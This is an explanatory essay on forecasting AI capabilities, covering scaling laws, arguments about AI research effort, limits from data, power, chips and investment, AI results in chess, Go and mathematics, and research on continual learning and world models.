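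The pattern has held while models grew a millionfold, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment that more than 100 experts prepared for governments. They warn that it is an observed regularity and may break down at scales nobody has tried. It also concerns technical error and is a weak guide to how useful a model will be. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5, for example, even though its improvements were in line with scaling laws.

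Scaling laws also do not predict which abilities a model will have. Overall error can fall steadily while a particular skill appears suddenly. For instance, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

Some of these jumps may come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and counts as solved only if every step is right. A model that gets 80% of steps right solves 11% of the problems, one that gets 90% right solves 35%, and one that gets 99% right solves 90%. Someone who tracked the individual steps would see steady progress. But to forecast an ability this way, researchers have to know in advance which steps it consists of, and nobody has such a list for scientific research.

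The faster progress since the first reasoning models in 2024 also shows how much depends on method. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Scaling laws for training did not predict this acceleration. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, concludes that compute trends and scaling laws carry real information about the future, but that the influential forecasting models built on them lack independent validation.

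### Could AI do more research than all of humanity?

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse make a case for superhuman AI that relies less on the ability of any one model. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add up the research work of all the AI systems in the world and measure it by the number of human researchers who could do the same. Their argument runs as follows:

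1. Human research effort grows by at most about 4% a year.
2. AI research effort grows about 25 times a year. The cost of running a model of given ability falls tenfold, and the compute available for running models grows 2.5 times.
3. At some point, AI research effort equals human research effort.
4. AI effort keeps growing quickly after that, so the world's total research effort, which used to grow by a few per cent a year, multiplies every year.
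5. More research effort brings faster technological progress, enough for a century's worth in a decade.

MacAskill and Moorhouse say AI effort is growing 600 times faster than human effort, because AI effort increases by 2,400% a year and human effort by 4%. If growth is measured by doubling time, the ratio is closer to 80, since human effort doubles about every 18 years and AI effort about every two and a half months.

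The 25-fold figure is uncertain. The estimate that running costs fall tenfold a year is based mainly on prices. The price of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) from a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell from $20 in late 2022 to about $0.04 within three years. Under a more cautious rule in a footnote to the paper, doubling running efficiency takes four times the effective training compute. Running costs would then fall only about threefold a year, and AI effort would grow about eightfold a year, which is still far faster than 4%.

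None of these steps strictly needs feedback from AI into AI research. The growth in step 2 is already happening with people in charge. In one scenario that MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate for the next decade, there is no self-sustaining loop and algorithmic progress slows to a factor of 2 a year, but AI effort still grows by a factor of at least 12 a year. With a loop, algorithms improve by a factor of 8 a year and AI effort grows by a factor of at least 50.

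In their most cautious case, AI catches up with human researchers only after training runs have stopped growing. AI's research effort then grows fivefold each year, or ten-million-fold in a decade, which in their model produces more than 300 years of progress at today's pace. This case has no self-sustaining loop, but it assumes that algorithms improve by a factor of 2.5 each year throughout. AI would be doing at least half of the world's research by then, so some of that improvement would surely come from AI. Without any algorithmic progress, the compute for running models would still double every year, which they calculate is just enough for a century of progress in a decade.

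Step 3 is harder to defend. It requires AI to do almost all the thinking that research involves, and scaling laws cannot be used to predict when that will happen. If AI remained poor at choosing research questions, a billionfold increase in its other work would not make up for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to catch up within two decades and think it could well happen within years. They rely on trends in benchmark scores and in the length of tasks AI can complete, but acknowledge that real research is messier than these benchmarks and tasks.

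One objection to step 5 is that research also needs laboratories, equipment and time. A clinical trial takes months however many researchers design it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics, computer science and some of biology depend much less on physical experiments, and that abundant AI labour could get far more out of each experiment.

MacAskill and Moorhouse already assume that researchers duplicate some of one another's work, so that 100 times the effort makes research only about 30 times as fast. The economist Phil Trammell suggested to them that if researchers take on the easily divided tasks first, the pace might rise only with the logarithm of their number. Ten million times the effort would then raise technological growth from about 1.5% a year to 19.6%, a thirteenfold gain. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that if ideas also get harder to find, it is no longer clear that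 a century of progress would happen in a decade. In a July 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Trammell argued that the output of millions of virtual researchers may be limited by how well their work can be divided, coordinated and recombined.

### Limits on data, power and chips

Genewein and colleagues suspect that the central question about scaling is whether it can continue for long enough. Data may be the first input to run short. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet holds about ten trillion tokens of high-quality text, and the largest training sets are already approaching that size and growing by a factor of 2.5 each year.

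Video could supply 100 to 1,000 times as many tokens, enough for another five to seven and a half years at that rate. But a video frame carries less meaning than a paragraph, so developers would need better ways to learn from it. Models can also generate training data. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In fields without these checks, such as strategy or creative writing, errors can build up from one generation of models to the next. A shortage of human text would therefore probably make progress more uneven, with the fastest gains where answers are easy to check.

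Electricity supply looks manageable until about 2030. Bengio and colleagues write that, on current trends, the largest training runs will need 4 to 16 gigawatts by then (one gigawatt can supply roughly a million US homes). They think planned US construction can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts if companies link data centres in different regions. The largest data centres today are approaching one gigawatt, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record doubles every ten months. At that rate, it would grow from one gigawatt to 4 in 20 months and to 16 in 40. Developers can also save power with designs that use only part of the model for each token.

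A new chip factory takes three to five years to build. Even so, one study that Bengio and colleagues cite finds it technically possible to train a model by 2030 with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023. Continuing the current trend would require only 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. Chips also lose time waiting for data from memory or other chips. This problem gets worse as models grow and may require new hardware designs.

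The leading companies also face a limit because some of their growth in compute came from taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow hardly any faster than the world's supply. Epoch AI also sees signs, though not statistically significant ones, that growth in chip sales has slowed further since 2024.

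### The limit on money

Investment is the factor least likely to keep up for a decade. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% in a year. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that capital spending by nine large cloud companies will rise 60%, from $957 billion in 2026 to over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

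If that spending grew 2.5 times a year instead, it would reach about $37 trillion in 2030, roughly a third of the world's current annual output. Even if it grew 60% a year, it would pass that level in 2034. The ten-billion-fold rise in effective compute therefore depends on either a much larger world economy or faster progress in chips and algorithms.

Companies have not yet run out of money. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at five of the largest would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so they would have to draw on savings or outside funding. But a case study of Anthropic in August concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Microsoft cut its spending plans for 2026 by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering capacity.

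One proposed way to fund further scaling is with revenue from AI itself. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and companies can spend such income on more chips. Unlike recursive self-improvement, this feedback loop depends on customers and investors, and people can still do all the research. Bengio and colleagues expect that companies may cut their investment sharply if revenue falls short of expectations.

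Progress would then slow but not stop. Epoch AI points out that companies with flat budgets would still add to their stock of chips for years, buy better ones and train new models. In the first table's terms, annual growth would drop from 11.25-fold to 4.5-fold as long as algorithms kept improving. MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious case needs less than a full spending boom. If chips keep improving by a factor of 1.5 a year, spending has to grow by about a third annually for the compute that runs AI to double each year.

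### Four scenarios for 2030

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) describes four scenarios based on these uncertainties, which Bengio and colleagues summarise.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | How it happens | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with close human support | Larger training runs stop paying off, investment drops or new algorithms fail to appear | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960 |
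| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can work on a computer but is poor at learning new skills | Scaling continues with lower returns and shortages of power, data and hardware | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that does many month-long professional tasks under high-level direction | Larger training runs, better reasoning and new algorithms, with no serious shortages before 2030 | Five decades of doubling computer power |
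| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people on cognitive tasks, but still lags on most physical ones | Scaling and major new algorithms, with growing help from AI coding assistants | The fall in the cost of DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues consider all four scenarios plausible and find little agreement among experts about which is most likely. Events in 2026 count against the first, in which progress levels off after 2025. In one survey they cite, experts gave AI a 50% chance of solving 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, by 2030. The writer Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026. The trend in the length of software tasks AI could complete suggested that it would manage projects lasting several days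 by the end of the decade, and OpenAI's research intern can already do some research tasks of that length. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, a similar exercise, includes trajectories in which progress slows, continues or takes off, but none in which it stops.

The fourth scenario is the only one in which AI matches or surpasses people across cognitive tasks by 2030, partly because AI helps develop AI. Scaling directed by people better fits the third scenario, in which AI in 2030 is an expert collaborator that still takes direction. On that path, AI would surpass people in the 2030s, just as spending on chips becomes hard to increase, so better algorithms would have to supply more of the progress than they have so far.

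## Mathematics and board games, where machines passed the best people

Machines have already passed the best people at chess, Go and, during 2026, solving open problems in mathematics. People designed these systems and directed most of the research behind them. All three fields are easier for machines than most intellectual work because checking whether an attempt succeeded takes little computation.

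### From amateur to champion in chess and Go

Chess programs took about thirty years to get from amateur to champion strength. In 1967 Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became the first to enter human tournaments, where it played like a modest club player. Belle, a machine from Bell Labs, reached master strength in 1983, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Much of the progress came from faster hardware, which let Deep Blue search about 200 million positions a second.

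Go has far more possible moves than chess, and programmers struggled to write rules for judging who is ahead. In 2008 the program MoGo beat a professional player, but only with a nine-stone handicap, or nine free moves at the start. By 2012 the program Zen could beat a top professional with four stones. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one with no handicap.

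Chess programs kept improving after they had passed people. Stockfish, an open-source program, could beat all of its developers from the start, and they have improved it steadily for over a decade. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) includes data from a third party that plays every development version 20,000 times against the same opponent on the same machine, so the results show progress in software alone. Stockfish gained about 675 points between 2013 and 2026 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength, or around 50 a year. By the usual formula, today's version would score about 98% against the 2013 one. The developers credited a language model in only one change, which made Stockfish 0.6% faster.

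### How AlphaZero learned from its own games

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. It has a neural network that looks at a position and gives a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the result. The network starts out guessing at random and improves in a cycle:

1. In each position, AlphaZero explores several hundred continuations, concentrating on those the network rates highly. This search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess.
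2. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game in this way until one side wins or the game is drawn.
3. Training adjusts the network so that it better predicts the moves the search preferred and the final result.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

Leaving out a small technical term, training minimises this quantity:

error = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here *z* is the game's result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and *v* is the network's forecast of it. For each move *a*, π(*a*) is the share of the search spent on that move and *p*(*a*) is the probability the network gave it. Nobody has to label good moves, because the search and the rules of the game supply both targets.

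AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training, and in a later match of 1,000 games it won 155 and lost 6. Training was that fast because about 5,000 specialised chips generated games in parallel. A single chip would have needed more than two years for the same work.

AlphaZero improved quickly using a network architecture, search method and training rule that people had fixed in advance, so its improvement was not recursive self-improvement. Its gains levelled off under that design.

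### Mathematics from 2023 to the Riemann hypothesis

Patel recalls that in 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* reports that high school mathematics was still a challenge for them in mid-2024. Specialised systems did much better. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which applies AlphaZero's method to formal proofs, and a companion program for geometry reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. General language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold in July 2025. By the end of that year, AI could solve problems that Epoch AI describes as designed for top human experts only.

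All these problems had known answers. The first open problems AI solved were mostly minor ones from a collection of 1,179 conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how language models helped find solutions to several. People had already been working through the collection at a good pace. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 Erdős problems changed from "open" to "solved" from January 2024 through August 2025, although some of these changes only reflected the rediscovery of an old solution.

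More important results followed in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) counts this among AI's significant autonomous contributions to research. In August, OpenAI published ten results from an unreleased version of its Astra model. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost only about $2,000.

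On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, worked on the problem for about 88 hours and spent 17 more writing and checking a formal version.

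People had a larger part in this than the 88 hours suggest. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) describes a dispute over priority. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on the problem with AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI started its agents on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had fallen. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work, but it could not rule out that data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. The rumours also helped, because they suggested that the problem was within reach and worth millions of dollars of computation. By Willison's figures, the 130 billion tokens used for Navier–Stokes would have cost about $6.5 million at public prices.

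OpenAI released papers on another 372 open problems on 6 October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems and that, by its own count, it fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The 372 are about 9% of the problems it tried, all of which experts had failed to solve. Each result took on average about three hours of computing on the ChatGPT Pro service, which the paper very roughly prices at $100 to $1,000.

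On 20 November, Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers, have a real part of exactly 1/2. Six weeks before the full proof, one of OpenAI's October papers had proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, a result that the mathematician Tim Santens had considered "complete science fiction" (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026). Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Claude released their proof only as computer code, with a four-page note and no paper.

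### Counting the solved problems

Companies publicise their successes, so famous results are a poor measure of the overall rate. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. This is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

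The ranking reflects how much mathematicians discuss a problem, which isn't the same as how deep or useful it is. Companies also target famous problems, so the rate for obscure ones may differ. Some solutions came from people with heavy AI assistance. These caveats couldn't plausibly explain a rate sixteen times the old record.

Among the 300 most-discussed problems in the count, counterexamples (single cases that disprove a general claim) made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 78 out of 372, in OpenAI's October release. These figures don't support the common suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

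### How much came before AI did AI research

AI made most of its progress from school arithmetic to research mathematics while it was doing little of the research on AI. AI systems reached the Olympiad gold standard in July 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. The first AI solutions to Erdős problems came around when Claude still led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research. People found the training methods behind these results and paid for the compute.

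The most famous results are harder to classify because they came between September and November 2026, when Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and OpenAI's staff were using coding agents heavily. AI's help must have brought these results forward to some extent.

METR's estimate allows a rough guess at how much later the Riemann hypothesis would have been settled without AI's help. Suppose that AI doubled the pace of progress from October 2025, and that the old pace would otherwise have continued. The 13 months to November 2026 then brought as much progress as 26 months would have without AI, which puts the date around December 2027. With a threefold speed-up, the top of the range METR considers plausible, the date would be January 2029. Both dates assume that mathematical ability follows METR's overall measure, which nobody has tested. But even the later date is only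 about two years after November 2026, so machines probably did not need a self-sustaining loop to pass people in this field.

### Why checkable proofs speed up training

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic. The kernel can check proofs that no person has read.

The Riemann proof shows how much weight such a check can bear. It ran to 17 million lines, far too many for human referees. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct on four grounds:

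- The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was the same as Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks and found that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

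Developers can use the same kind of check to train a model. They give the model a problem, let it make many attempts, and adjust it so that successful lines of reasoning become more likely. An accepted proof has the same function as a won game in AlphaZero's training. People don't have to grade the attempts, and the model can go beyond the human examples it first learned from. METR suggests that the shift from imitating human text to training on checked results may explain why language models went from almost no discoveries in early 2025 to many in 2026.

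Checking also makes unreliable attempts useful. If a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 tries, 1,000 independent tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one, and 5,000 tries have a 99% chance. A checker picks out the correct proof automatically. In a field without a checker, somebody would have to search for the correct answer among thousands of plausible failures.

A proof checker cannot verify that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians meant to ask. Experts had settled this in advance for the Riemann hypothesis. In OpenAI's October release, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

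Checking a proof also does not explain why the theorem is true. Rubinstein used several AI models to write a guide to the Riemann proof for human readers. Its second draft is 265 pages and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not fully prove. A shorter formal proof of 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November, which may make this work easier.

### Asking questions and founding new fields

Toby Ord argues in his August 2026 essay *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that proof is only one part of mathematics and not the deepest. He places AI's results in a long history of automation. Calculators took over arithmetic, which used to fill about half the working lives of eminent mathematicians. Software then took over most symbolic manipulation, such as solving equations. Proof is next, but mathematicians would still have to choose the questions and invent new fields.

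Ord argues that there are too many possible mathematical questions to work through one by one. More possible statements are short enough to fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond, but took them in order, would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out. Mathematicians find important questions without considering most of the unimportant ones, and Ord sees very little evidence that AI can do the same. There is no good benchmark for this skill, so there is no good reward for training it.

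AI may be slower to learn to choose good questions than to find proofs because it lacks a reward to learn from. A checker can reject a false proof in seconds, but mathematicians may need decades to learn whether a question was fruitful. The huge number of possible questions is a weaker reason to expect slow progress, since the number of possible proofs also grows very quickly with their length, and AI has learned to find good ones without trying them all.

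Creating new fields is even harder to reward, and Ord considers it the most important work in the history of mathematics. Before probability theory, nobody could state a question about expected values or variance. Ord thinks someone could have explained the main ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of them for two thousand years. Ord allows that AI may soon learn to create new fields too.

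Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions or start new fields. The reply is correct, and the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results, which both came after Ord wrote, strengthened it. People had posed these problems long before, and AI could far exceed the best mathematicians at solving them while still depending on people to choose the next ones.

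The reply does not show that AI can do without that list, but the October results are evidence that it can at least use existing ideas creatively. The mathematician Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two unrelated problems used a favourite trick from his own papers. But combining known ideas to reach a known goal still falls some way short of inventing probability theory.

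The disagreement matters more for forecasts about other fields than for judging what AI has already done in mathematics. Patel argues that AI companies care whether a method works, whereas mathematicians want to understand, so an AI that only solves well-defined problems would be worth more in AI research than in mathematics.

### Whether discoveries have accelerated elsewhere

METR's note on discovery, by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, gives some reason to doubt that success in mathematics carries over easily to other fields. In August 2026, they looked for changes in the rate of public discoveries, whether or not AI was credited.

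| Measure | Earlier rate | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws reported in cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Security flaws reported in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| New combinatorics papers online | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Strength of Stockfish | About 50 Elo points a year | No acceleration |
| Fastest known method for multiplying very large matrices | Last improved in 2024 | No improvement |

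METR found that discoveries had accelerated sharply for security flaws and probably for mathematics, but not clearly for algorithm optimisation. More discoveries did not always mean more important ones, as the number of flaws that attackers are known to exploit grew much more slowly than the number reported. For mathematics, METR found only three problems solved with AI in 2026 across five well-known lists, which it called weak evidence. The autumn results have since made that evidence much stronger.

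The optimisation results are harder to explain, because these problems are also easy to check. One of them, the nanoGPT competition, is a small-scale version of AI research in which people try to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. AI had made five of the recorded improvements by August, but they accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. Easy checking is evidently not enough to produce many discoveries in quick succession.

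METR offers several possible explanations. People may have spent far more on looking for security flaws, or the problems may suit language models better. Companies may also keep their best algorithms secret, and Anthropic has limited how much its public models help with developing frontier AI. METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled fits this last explanation. If it is right, public records will understate how far AI has sped up AI research.

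### Papers that their authors may not understand

Professional Go players could keep competing with each other after AlphaGo, but djbinder points out that once a machine has proved a theorem, it stays proved for mathematicians too. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, but expected that people who understood the ideas could do many new things with them. That gives mathematicians plenty of work, provided their institutions reward understanding.

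Conferences have begun to change their rules for this reason. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the past two years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* forecast 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without limits. Even with limits, STOC lists 1,665 submissions. Its organisers say AI now lets people write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field, so a good paper is no longer good evidence that its authors could explain it.

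For STOC 2027, nobody may submit more than five papers, and all submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI. Each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits. The organisers call these rules experiments. Others want to reorganise the system more thoroughly, as Feige (2026) does in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*.

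Universities are likely to have a similar problem when they hire. A long list of publications used to suggest that candidates knew a field well, and hiring committees may now have to test their knowledge directly.

In sciences that depend on experiments, the bottleneck is more likely to move to testing, because new drugs and materials have no equivalent of a proof checker. If AI suggests hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them, the backlog of untested ideas will grow even as each scientist gets more done.

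## New learning methods and learning on the job

In mathematics, models can learn from their own attempts because a checker shows immediately whether a proof is right. Most jobs have no such checker, and today's models largely stop learning once their developers release them. Some researchers therefore expect AI to surpass people more through better learning methods than through extra compute. Learning in the real world takes time, so this path could be gradual. But the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a brain-like learning method could go from obscurity to superintelligence within two years, even if AI never redesigned itself.

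### What today's models lack

Developers first train a large model to predict human-written text. They then fine-tune it, increasingly by having it practise on artificial tasks, and freeze its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that this method will not produce AGI without additions.

The most obvious gap is lasting learning. A model can pick up a user's preferences during a session but loses them when the session ends. Updating its parameters would preserve the lesson, but new training can overwrite what a neural network learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The usual workaround is to save written notes. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions,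 which would not teach anyone to play.

Models may also lack a good world model, meaning an internal representation of how a situation changes and how each action would affect it. They have learned mostly from records of people's actions. For example, a medical case report might describe what a doctor did but leave out much of what the doctor saw, or what would have happened under a different treatment.

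Many researchers are trying to add continual learning, the ability to keep learning after release, to existing models. Others want to replace these models. Genewein and colleagues think such a paradigm shift is almost impossible to forecast, so nobody can extrapolate its date the way they can extrapolate growth in compute.

### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton are prominent researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people is unlikely to produce superhuman ability in many important fields. Good human data is running out, and it cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made. Human ratings also limit what a model can learn, because it gets no credit for an idea its raters fail to appreciate.

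They propose systems that learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Their example of a health assistant shows how this could work:

1. The assistant follows one user for months or years and keeps what it learns.
2. The user asks to get fitter, and the assistant turns this goal into a reward based on measurements such as resting heart rate, sleep and steps taken.
3. Its world model predicts how those measurements would change if it recommended, say, a local gym or a health podcast.
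4. It makes the recommendation with the better predicted result, observes what happens and corrects its world model.
5. If the user is unhappy with the results, the assistant changes how the reward combines the measurements.

The system learns mostly from the measurements, with a small amount of human feedback to correct its goal. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this does not guarantee a system will pursue what people want. They also expect job losses and fewer chances for people to step in when a system acts on its own for long periods.

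Silver and Sutton's best evidence is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. But a proof checker responds far faster than a human body. The assistant would wait weeks to learn whether its advice had worked, and a new drug would still need a clinical trial. Silver and Sutton think such delays may naturally slow AI self-improvement.

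Both now run companies based on these ideas. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. It plans to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning and will use Nvidia chips in Google's cloud, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

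Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any AI or simulator, so a system has to keep updating what it knows. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". These are still ambitions, and the largest successes so far in learning from experience have come from language models that first imitated people and then practised on checkable problems.

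### World models

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, set out a design centred on a world model in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). An encoder turns sensory input into a compact description. The world model predicts the descriptions that would follow from a series of actions, and the system scores them against its goals. It adjusts the actions until the predicted outcome is good, takes the first one, and repeats the process with new input.

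LeCun wants the system to learn by predicting these descriptions, without having to predict every pixel. In simplified form, training minimises:

error = distance between P(E(now), action) and E(next)

*E* is the encoder and *P* is the predictor. In a video of a street, nobody can predict how each leaf will move, but a good description can leave out the leaves and keep the cars. The training method has to prevent the encoder from giving every scene the same description, because that would make the error zero and the model useless.

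A system with a good world model can predict the results of actions before taking them, so it needs less practice in the real world. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how to pick up and place objects with robot arms in laboratories it had not trained in. This is impressive for so little robot data, but small children can do the same task. LeCun has since left Meta and founded a company to develop world models.

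### Pooling lessons across copies

If a model could learn on the job, its copies could learn many jobs at once. Patel expects this to produce what he calls a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion":

1. A company develops a model that learns on the job about as well as a person does.
2. Firms put copies of it to work in many occupations.
3. Each copy learns from its own successes and mistakes.
4. The company merges these lessons into one shared model.
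5. Every copy can then draw on what all the others have learned, so the system knows more jobs than any person could.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes one way to merge what specialised agents learn, and credits the idea to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. The agents bring their lessons back to a "hive mind" model, which learns from them in batches. The learning method can stay the same throughout, so this is not recursive self-improvement in the strict sense.

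Suppose 10,000 copies of an AI system each work 8,000 hours a year, which is nearly round the clock. Together they gain 80 million hours of experience a year. A person who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years gains 80,000 hours, so each year the copies gain as much experience as 1,000 human careers. Spread evenly over 100 occupations, that is ten careers in each.

The system could surpass people in breadth even if it learned very slowly. If it needed 100 hours to learn what a person learns in one, it would still gain the equivalent of four years' experience in each of the 100 occupations every year. It would have a full career's experience in each after ten years, or after about five weeks if it ran as a million copies.

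Pooling also exposes the system to situations that few people ever encounter. The table shows the chance of encountering a rare situation at least once, assuming these situations occur at random.

| Experience in one occupation | Arises once in 10,000 hours | Once in 1 million hours | Once in 100 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's career | Over 99% | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| 100 copies for a year | Over 99% | 55% | 0.8% |
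| 10,000 copies for a year | Over 99% | Over 99% | 55% |
| 1 million copies for a year | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Each additional copy of an AI system tends to add less new learning, because extra copies mostly add rarer situations. Patel expects the first 1,000 AI consultants to learn a great deal and the next 1,000 less, and doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. Rare cases may matter much more in medicine or aviation than in consulting.

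More copies cannot speed up learning when the results take years. A million copies that each plant an orchard must still wait several years for the fruit. The five-week figure therefore applies only to work where results come quickly. It also holds only if customers let the company learn from their data and if merging one copy's lessons does not erase another's.

### When models might learn like people

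In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. In December, he predicted that companies would soon release early versions of continual learning, but that it might take another five to ten years to reach human level. He expected competitors to copy each advance, so that no company would get far ahead.

In reply to Patel's June essay, an *AI 2027* co-author gave even odds that a method for learning on the job would be found by the end of 2028, because automated AI research would speed up the search. Until then, developers could retrain models on workplace data every week and eventually every day. In December, Patel found it implausible that an AI researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build that ability. His 2026 forecasts are much shorter, and closer to the co-author's.

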